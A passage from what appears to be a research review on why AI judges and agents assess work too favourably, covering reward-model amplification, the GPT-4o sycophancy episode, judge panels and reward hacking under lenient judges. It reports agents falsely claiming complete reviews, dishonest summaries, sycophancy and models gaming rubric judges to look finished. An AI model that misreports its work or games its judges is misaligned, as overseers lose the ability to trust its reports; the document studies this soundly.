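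The two errors can occur together, though. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some of its reports the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the proof line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described what it expected to see, which would make both the proof and the check look better than they were.

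A more direct test would give a model the same log twice, once as its own work and once as another agent's. If the model inflated both, leniency would be a good explanation. If it inflated only its own, that would point to self-preference or a habit of claiming success. Anthropic's test of honesty in code summaries comes fairly close to this, since the model summarises a prepared log containing failures that a user would probably miss. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports dishonest summary rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the reader in three-quarters of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so a model that reports the failures in a log can evidently still fail to disclose work it has not done.

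Flattery of a particular user explains little of this. The prompts in OverclaimBench expressed no opinion for the agent to agree with, so the false claims weren't sycophancy in the strict sense. Still, anyone who asks for a review hopes to hear it is finished, and nobody has tested whether agents overclaim less when only another program will read the report. In the research experiment, the agent repeated the training runs to raise a score, which fits trying to appear successful better than wanting to please. Anthropic also found that suppressing Mythos 5's internal awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks, so its reporting may depend partly on whether it expects to be graded.

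Most of these studies were unlikely to detect agents understating their work. OverclaimBench automatically classed every run that touched all the files as complete, without sending the report to the judge, so it would have missed an agent that read everything but said it had read only a sample. This test also hid some overclaims, because an agent could touch a file without reading all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and its run was classed as complete. Yang and colleagues' first collection depends on developers' complaints, and few developers complain that an agent did more than it said. Their random sample could include understatements, but they don't say how many of the errors were understatements and how many were overstatements.

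Ivanov and colleagues compared the final state of the company's records with the correct result, so they could have detected both overstatement and understatement. Their agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had achieved it, and so rarely understated their work. This is the best evidence here that agents' mistakes about their own work are mostly overstatements, though it comes from only 20 scenarios and two older models.

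## Whether the bias comes from human text or from preference training

Preference training can turn a slight tendency towards pleasant answers into a strong one, and OpenAI once withdrew a model after something like this happened. It is much less clear that preference training explains why AI assessments are favourable. By one measure, post-training makes some model families more optimistic and others less optimistic. In a direct test on research proposals, a base model was just as lenient as the assistant built from it.

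### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, the reward, and assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The formula also works backwards, so a developer can infer the gap from the raters' choices:

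reward of A − reward of B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If raters choose an admiring assessment of a business plan over a critical one 55% of the time, the reward gap between the two is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2.

The developer next trains the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as. In the standard version, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model

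The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the price of moving away. If the original model gives admiring answers a share p of the time and the trained one a share q, the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant,

q × gap − β × [q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

At the maximum, a tiny change in q makes no difference, which gives

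q ÷ (1 − q) = p ÷ (1 − p) × exp(gap ÷ β)

More generally, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward ÷ β). This is the formula from Shapira and colleagues again, but their β is the inverse of this one. Here, a small β means that the reward changes the probabilities a lot.

With a gap of 0.2 and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an admiring answer by e², or about 7.4, so even odds become 88:12. This is the same as raising the raters' odds of 55:45 to the tenth power, because the gap is the logarithm of those odds. With β at 1, the assistant would give an admiring answer 55% of the time, matching the raters.

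The illustration relies on several assumptions:

- The raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model has learned them perfectly.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.
- All admiring answers earn the same reward, as do all critical ones.
- The original model is equally likely to give either kind of answer.

The third assumption leaves out a complication. For example, a model might have ten equally likely admiring answers. Raters prefer each of the first nine to any critical answer by 55:45, but the tenth is so gushing that they prefer any critical answer to it by 95:5. The average reward for admiration is then about 0.11 points below the reward for criticism, so very light training would make admiration slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, however, training would almost eliminate the gushing answer, favour the other nine, and raise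 the share of admiring answers to 87%. Raters who reject blatant flattery may therefore not prevent milder flattery.

### Whether raters and reward models favour pleasant answers

The calculation applies only if raters already have a preference that training can amplify, and the best evidence of such a preference concerns sycophancy. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that several commercial assistants were sycophantic. They also analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after Sharma's team allowed for truthfulness and other qualities.

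Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward models also give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the corrections higher on average for most questions, but scored agreement higher for roughly 30% to 40% of them.

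When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement got higher rewards and fell on the others. This supports the second half of the argument, that optimising for a reward amplifies whatever behaviour the reward is higher for. But it doesn't show that praise gets higher rewards when the user has expressed no view, which would be needed to explain the results of most studies of grading and reviewing.

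*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that reward models scored positive words such as "love" above negative words such as "murderers" as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever. These results are mostly evidence that reward models can distinguish fitting answers from unfitting ones, so they are less relevant to positivity bias than the first result alone suggests.

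Some asymmetry remains. With the "greatest" question, eight of the ten reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. With the "worst" question, only five distinguished more finely among negative words. The researchers suggest that the usual way of collecting preferences may contribute, because developers ask raters which answer is better rather than which is worse.

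They also found that most of the reward models gave common words higher scores, regardless of the question. For the "worst" question, eight models still did so after controlling for how positive or negative the words were. They suspect that this preference comes from the base model. Positive words are more common in human writing, so a preference for common words would give a reward model a slight positivity bias that didn't come from raters.

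### From training data to reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces such preferences to the training data. It covers five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers rewrote answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared four reward models' choices with people's.

All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preferences, and the researchers checked a sample of 2,500 pairs from it. When only one of the two answers used jargon, the raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, almost exactly the slight preference in the business-plan example. The reward models seem to have exaggerated this preference. In the controlled test, they disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the jargon pairs, mostly by favoring jargon too much.

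An imbalance in the data doesn't always make reward models favor a feature more than people do. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, and the reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of the controlled pairs, but people shown the same pairs liked the lists about as much. Jargon may also have accompanied better answers in the original data, in which case the raters were choosing quality and the reward models mistakenly learned to favor jargon itself.

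The researchers changed these preferences by adding pairs to the data in which the rejected answer contained a lot of the unwanted feature, then retraining the reward models. Disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For sycophancy it rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already been choosing sycophantic answers less often than people did.

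That last result casts some doubt on the idea that reward models magnify a human weakness for flattery. Three commercial assistants acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Shapira and colleagues see their findings as a reason to replace human feedback with written rules or supervision by AI models, so that assistants don't inherit raters' biases. If the AI supervisors choose flattering answers more often than people do, the change could make assistants more sycophantic.

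None of the five features is unearned praise for a piece of work. The closest measurement is in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which found little difference in tone between the answers that raters chose and those they rejected. But a preference as small as 51:49 would be easy to miss, and by the formula, with β at 0.1, it would turn 50:50 odds into 60:40.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. Users quickly noticed it had become much more flattering. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

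OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

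OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

This is the closest thing to a real-world demonstration of the argument. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, and within days its model was flattering people more. The trial also suggests that users prefer a more pleasant model, at least for a while. However, the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI didn't publish a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

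The episode also shows that a reward signal can restrain flattery as well as encourage it. If OpenAI's main signal was limiting sycophancy, the effect of preference training depends on what the developer rewards and how heavily it weights each reward.

### Comparing base models with their assistants

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the assistants that developers had built from them. The comparison keeps the architecture and the original training text the same, so any difference should come from post-training. They used Skew, their measure of optimism in forecasts:

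| Model | Base model's Skew | Assistant's Skew | Base answers in a usable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | At least 91% |
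| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | At least 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

Post-training raised Skew in all four Llama models and lowered it in all five Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model started with a negative score and ended with a more negative one, so post-training didn't simply remove a bias from the Qwen models. Six of the base models have positive scores and five have negative ones. The base models average about −1.5, and the assistants average about +7. If Skew measured optimism, these figures would be evidence against the idea that human text alone makes models optimistic.

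Cho and Koshiyama warn that some answers are missing because base models often ignore instructions about format. The two larger Llama base models gave a usable reply only about 60% of the time. They report that the unusable replies were due to format and didn't depend on whether the question was about success or failure. They treat the single Gemma pair and the Mistral pair, which is missing about nine in ten base answers, as no more than pilots.

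The small Llama models may have been unable to do the task. The 1B model's Skew of −33.7 means that its estimates for success and failure added up to only about 66 rather than 100. If it couldn't do the task, post-training taught it to answer the question more than it changed how optimistic its estimates were. The change in the Llama family shrank steadily as the models got larger, from about 41 points to 15, as one would expect if part of it came from the smaller base models' inability to do the task.

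A larger problem is that Skew may reflect agreement with the outcome named in the question rather than optimism. Post-training may just have made the Llama models more agreeable and the Qwen models less so. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could check this by comparing the average estimates for success and failure in each pair.

The comparison also doesn't isolate preference training. Cho and Koshiyama think Llama's training rewarded helpfulness more, while Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more. Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger chatbot, so the biggest shift in the table may have come from that chatbot. Cho and Koshiyama present all three explanations as hypotheses.

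### A base model that is just as lenient

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested how models judge plans for machine-learning research. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and asked models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the idea. They classed proposals as weak or strong by the original reviewers' soundness scores and left out papers with middling scores.

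With an ordinary prompt, twelve assistants approved an average of 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. The original reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't, so Ho and colleagues asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak.

Ho and colleagues also compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3.5-35B. The base model rejected 19.0% of the weak proposals and the assistant rejected 19.2%. Post-training seems to have had no effect on this model's leniency, so the leniency came from its training text or from an inability to detect the faults.

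Missing faults probably doesn't fully explain the leniency. Within the same family, a model with 2 billion parameters rejected 31.0% of the weak proposals and approved 71.8% of the strong ones, while the 35-billion-parameter model rejected 19.2% and approved 92.8%. The larger model was better at telling weak proposals from strong ones (its sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the smaller one), but it also approved more of the weak ones. If leniency came only from missing faults, the larger model should have approved fewer weak proposals.

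This is one pair of models from one family, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Recent base models are also trained partly on AI-written text, because the web now contains a lot of it and developers often add more on purpose. A base model could therefore pick up an assistant's habits without any preference training of its own.

### Why sycophancy may be different

Studies of sycophancy point to a much larger role for post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers to follow a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a suggestion from the user. The assistants sometimes did, but the base models almost never. Of the seven kinds of cue, only the suggested answer left a clear trace in the base models' internal activity.

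In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, the ten components that carried a user's opinion most strongly had more than twice as much effect in the assistant as in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051). The two studies are consistent if base models have a tendency to go along with an opinion that is too weak to change their answers, and post-training strengthens it. Alternatively, assistants may just make more use of everything in a prompt, including misleading cues.

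If sycophancy mostly appears during post-training but leniency towards research proposals is already present in the base model, the two biases have partly different origins. The GPT-4o episode would then be weak evidence about why AI judges approve bad work.

### The case for human text

In Marks and Vollberg's study, the base model Llama-3.1-405B rated gains more intensely than losses, which is some evidence that the bias comes from human text. On a scale from −50 to +50, its average fitted rating was about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5.

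Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model learned how good or bad outcomes are from the way people talk about them. Bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones, but people use positive words more often. A model that learns only from the words could therefore view events more favourably than the people who wrote about them.

They call the result preliminary, for good reasons. It comes from an earlier round of the study with slightly different prompts, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. Gains outweighed losses in 62% of the 60 simulated participants, so the pattern was far from uniform. The prompts also took the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model may have been imitating chatbots described in its training data rather than people in general.

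Without a matching assistant, the study can't show whether post-training would have made the gap larger or smaller. The nearest comparison is the Llama-3.1-70B assistant, the only one of nine that didn't consistently rate gains above losses. This suggests that post-training may have reduced the gap in this family, but the 70B assistant is also smaller and received different prompts.

Lee's argument about unpublished failures is more specific to scientific work. In a survey of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6%. But more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. Lee argues that AI reviewers may therefore be unable to recognize a failing study and may judge flawed work too favorably.

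This remains untested. Besides the clinical-trial forecasts described earlier, Lee proposes an experiment that would vary the background material models receive about each trial: none, related successes, related failures, both, or both with an explanation of why the failures happened. Lee expects showing only successes to make the forecasts worse and adding failures to improve them.

That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't reveal where the bias came from, because records of similar trials should help almost any forecaster, whether or not its training was one-sided. Lee also plans to look at the chances models give to trials that later failed. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give many of those trials a reasonable chance, so the fair comparison is between the average forecast for all trials and the share that succeeded.

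Lee's hypothesis predicts leniency in a base model, so the result from Ho and colleagues is consistent with it. The result is equally consistent with the model having learned to approve plans from some other kind of text, such as product reviews or encouraging comments on web forums.

### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence so far shows that post-training can move a model's forecasts in either direction and that optimising a reward amplifies the preferences built into it. It doesn't yet show that raters prefer unearned praise when nobody has stated a view, or that training on one-sided text makes models lenient. To test both, researchers would have to train copies of the same model that differ in only one respect at a time.

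To test the role of preference training, researchers could start with pairs of assessments of the same work that are equally wrong in opposite directions. If an essay deserves a 6, one assessment gives it a 7 and the other a 5. Human raters would choose between them without knowing the right mark. The share choosing the 7 would measure the raters' preference for positivity, which none of the studies above measures directly.

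The researchers would then compare four copies of one model. They would train the first on the raters' actual choices, the second on choices altered so that the generous and harsh assessments each win half the time, and the third on pairs in which the more accurate assessment always wins. The fourth would get no preference training. If raters' tastes cause the bias, the first copy should be clearly more lenient than the second. If the bias comes from human text, the first, second and fourth should be about equally lenient.

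Varying β would test this amplification. If a model starts out equally likely to give favourable and unfavourable answers, a 55:45 preference for favourable ones should lead it to give them about 60% of the time with β at 0.5, 73% at 0.2 and 88% at 0.1. If the bias stayed the same as β changed, it would have to come from something other than the amplification.

To test the effect of text, the researchers could continue training two copies of the base model before any post-training. They would train one on reports of failed experiments, rejected papers and cancelled projects, and the other on a similar number of reports of successes on the same subjects. Giving both copies the same post-training would then show whether any difference between them survives it. Training on failures might also improve a model's ability to detect faults, so the researchers would need to measure that ability separately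 from the model's threshold for accepting work.

All the copies should assess work with known answers, such as code, papers with planted errors and forecasts of events that have since happened, with plenty of good work mixed in. For the base models, the researchers could read the probability of each possible verdict directly, which would avoid unusable answers. They would need roughly 1,600 bad items per copy, or fewer if both copies judge the same ones, to detect a difference of five percentage points between two copies that each accept about half of the bad work. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

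## What favourable judges do to AI-assisted oversight

Developers can't read everything their AI systems produce, so they have other AI systems check it. A lenient judge lets much of the bad work through, and in training it can reward an agent for work that only looks finished. Adding more judges often doesn't help, because they tend to miss the same faults. Stricter judges and direct checks of files help, but they reject good work or leave some cases undecided.

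### Where AI judges come between systems and people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that AI judges have become the dominant way to evaluate language models. Someone choosing between two models may see only an AI judge's scores.

Judges also supply rewards in training. For tasks such as giving medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers can write a list of criteria (a rubric) and have a judge decide which ones each answer meets. Training requires too many verdicts for people to do the marking. *OSReward* calculates that even a modest training run needs 51,200. Some judges in use are known to be lenient. In a test, the one in *LiteGUI* (2026) accepted 94.5% of the high-quality attempts, but nearly a fifth of the attempts it accepted weren't high-quality.

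A third use is reading records too long for people to review. When Anthropic audits a model, an investigator model probes it in 2,300 simulated sessions and a separate judge model scores its behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic uses this audit to compare models, and reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than another Claude model. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A lenient judge at any of these stages can hide a problem from the people who would act on it.

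### What a lenient judge lets through

Suppose a judge passes 96% of good work and 75% of bad work, much like the judges of feedback on students' code described earlier. If half of 1,000 pieces are bad, it passes 480 good ones and 375 bad ones. Good work then makes up 56% of what it passes, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.96 ÷ 0.75, or 1.28, regardless of how much of the work being judged is good. If 90% of that work is good, 92% of what passes will be good, and if 10% is good, 12% of what passes will be.

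Its rejections are much more informative. When half the work is bad, 86% of what it rejects is bad. An overseer who reads only the rejected work would therefore think the judge was doing well, even though three-quarters of the bad work went through unread.

### Why more judges may not help

The obvious remedy is to ask several judges, but the result depends on how one combines their verdicts:

| Rule | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Share of passed work that is good |
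|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| Majority of three independent judges | 99.5% | 84% | 54% |
| All three independent judges must agree | 88% | 42% | 68% |
| Either rule, if the judges make identical errors | 96% | 75% | 56% |

A majority vote makes the leniency worse, because voting improves accuracy only when each voter is right more than half the time, and these judges are right about bad work only a quarter of the time. Bad work passes if at least two of three judges accept it, which has a probability of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84. With nine judges, the probability rises to 0.95.

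Requiring all three to agree cuts the figure to 0.75³, or 42%, but also rejects about 12% of the good work. The minority veto that Jain and colleagues tried works on a similar principle.

Real judges fall somewhere between independent and identical. A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right just 91% of the time, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. A third of the sentences were the ones people disagreed about most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

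Two studies from July 2026 show how much the correlation depends on which judges are used. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model for several verdicts. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, making five votes equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, making five votes equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found an average correlation of 0.36, with 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. That panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge.

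Correlation weakens the unanimity rule too. Yang, Hou and Yang model a jury by letting some items be harder than others. In their model, if the correlation on bad work is 0.39, three judges who must all agree would pass 57% of it, compared with 42% if there were no correlation. With a correlation of 0.95, they would pass 74%. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a training system that queries a judge several times and requires unanimous agreement, which reduced wrong acceptances. The Qwen3 results suggest that some judges would improve little with this method.

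Different kinds of AI judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a model that gives only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, without writing any reasoning. When it was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On most of the scales tested, these judges scored work lower than people did, so shared errors can be harsh as well as lenient.

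The effective number of voters shows how much random error a panel averages out, so it doesn't measure leniency either. In the table, the majority of three does worse than one judge even though the judges' errors are uncorrelated.

### Judges of computer-use agents

*OSReward* provides the broadest test of judges that check agents' work. It covers 27 models and 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Human annotators judged 440 of the attempts successful and 579 failed. The AI judges made three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections, and the strongest judges made about twice as many. In two-thirds of all the errors, the judge took an unfinished task as finished.

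Part of this ratio arises because more attempts failed than succeeded. A judge equally likely to misjudge either kind of attempt would make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. After adjusting for this, the judges were still about 2.3 times as likely to accept a failed attempt as to reject a successful one.

*OSReward* also includes a harder set of 284 attempts, drawn mostly from those that had divided the annotators. The results for six of the judges were:

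| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 97.7% | 2.5% |

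On the hard set, GPT-4o passed 83% of the failures, which suggests that the judge in the worked example is realistic. But the researchers chose these failures partly because their records read like those of completed tasks, so GPT-4o was more lenient here than it would be on ordinary failures. Haiku, unlike GPT-4o, was strict.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account, but ignoring everything the agent wrote is not a good solution. When the researchers removed both its reasoning and its list of actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points, so a judge needs the record of what the agent did much more than the agent's commentary.

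A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the attempts, but there is no way to tell from the votes which one.

### Whether lenient rewards teach agents to look finished

In training, an agent attempts a task several times, a judge marks the attempts, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat those that passed. If a failed attempt passes because it looks finished, training reinforces whatever made it look that way. Making work look finished is often easier than finishing it, so the agent may learn to do that instead.

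A mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) suggests otherwise. In this model, good attempts become more common as long as the judge passes a larger share of good work than of bad. A judge that passes 96% and 75% meets this condition, so its leniency only slows learning down:

speed of improvement ∝ (share of good work passed − share of bad work passed) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

When half of the attempts are bad, this gives 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.6 for the lenient judge and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for a perfect one. An agent trained with the lenient judge would learn in the right direction, but about 30% as fast as with a perfect judge.

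The result depends on every failure having the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that three-quarters of failures look finished and always pass, while the other quarter never pass. The judge still passes 75% of bad work, but it passes failures that look finished more often than real successes (100% against 96%). Training would then slightly favour work that only looks finished.

Random errors seem fairly harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code, with some of the verdicts on that code made deliberately wrong. Raising the share of failed attempts marked as passing from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, though each figure comes from a single run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real software tests that missed some bugs, and the share of wrongly passed programs did not grow during training. Even so, nearly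 half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

AI judges make less random errors, and the results are worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias part of a judge's score while true quality stays the same or falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model to answer medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while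 GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount couldn't have caused the gap between the two curves to change. The stronger judge may have changing errors of its own, but the trained model's answers also became more uniform and formulaic, as one would expect if the model had found a shortcut. Ignoring a random third to half of the criteria at each training step reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

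Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%.

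This rise doesn't prove that the model was learning to exploit the judge. Once real improvement slows, mistaken credits will make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more common than before. Scores on a separate medical benchmark are better evidence. The model's score peaked partway through training with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, while with the better judge it kept rising.

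The most direct evidence on agents comes from robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues that compared two rewards. A learned reward model raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 points, but also raised its rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. A simulator's own task-completion signal raised the success rate without significantly increasing that error. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on an AI judge's verdicts earned increasing reward on a simulated assembly task but never completed it.

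*Vero* (2026) and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) both report that language models can also learn to praise their own work when a judge rewards them. In *Vero*, stricter instructions to the judge were enough to stop this. None of these experiments compared how honestly agents reported unfinished work when they differed only in whether they were trained on lenient or strict verdicts. So it is still unclear whether lenient rewards explain the false claims of complete reviews in OverclaimBench.

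### What stricter judges cost

Stronger models are usually stricter judges, but they wrongly accept fewer failures partly because they reject more of everything. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge of web tasks. The judge then wrongly accepted 10% of failures, down from 45%, but wrongly rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%. Their own system, the Universal Verifier, picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. It wrongly accepted 1% of failures and wrongly rejected 32% of successes.

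If half of 1,000 attempts are failures, the original judge would pass 380 good attempts and 225 bad ones. The upgraded judge would pass 280 good and 50 bad, and the Universal Verifier 340 good and 5 bad. Compared with the original judge, the Universal Verifier would pass 40 fewer good attempts and 220 fewer bad ones, a trade-off that a developer collecting training examples could reasonably accept. However, the test set had only 140 attempts, so the Universal Verifier's true rate of wrong acceptances could be several times higher than 1%.

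Stricter rewards may also produce better agents. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose judge at first passed any attempt that met at least one of several conditions. The developers switched to a list of specific conditions that all had to hold, and the agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. They also began judging each attempt five times, so strictness may not account for the whole gain.

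Cost is another obstacle. At the prices given in *OSReward*, the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers therefore trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would produce them for about $68. Training raised the share of failures it caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, close to the rate of the best commercial judges, but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 98.9% to 86.6%. On the hard set, it still missed more than 40% of failures.

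False alarms matter most when problems are rare. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 agent sessions, 100 of which involve misconduct. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, people have to read 1,080 sessions to find 90 real cases. Overseers may therefore choose to make the monitor somewhat lenient. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, repeatedly adjusted its monitor for cheating in tests to reduce false alarms. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

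Human judges can also be too lenient. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed real failures at first, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Measuring the leniency and subtracting it

The correction formula given earlier estimates how much of the work is good but can't identify the bad pieces, and it works only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

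They often don't. Rosset and colleagues compared the judges built into three benchmarks with the Universal Verifier, using attempts by a small agent called Fara-7B and another based on GPT-5. Taking the Universal Verifier as correct, the built-in judges were more lenient to the GPT-5 agent every time:

| Benchmark | Fara-7B's failures accepted | GPT-5 agent's failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
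| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

The GPT-5 agent's failures may simply have come closer to success. But the shift is large enough to make a correction backfire. On Online-Mind2Web, the built-in judge passed 62.0% of the GPT-5 agent's attempts. With the error rates measured on Fara-7B, the formula gives

(0.62 − 0.23) ÷ (0.83 − 0.23) = 0.65

or 65%. The Universal Verifier passed only 48.6%, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

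Leniency can also change during training. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, a correction based on the initial gap between the two judges would have been 15 points too small by the end. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, an unchanged judge accepted 31.1% of one kind of robot failure at first and 50.0% of those that remained later. The evidence from *MobileGym* (2026) is much weaker. Its judge misjudged 8.5% of a phone agent's attempts before training and 11.9% afterwards, but there were only 12 errors in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

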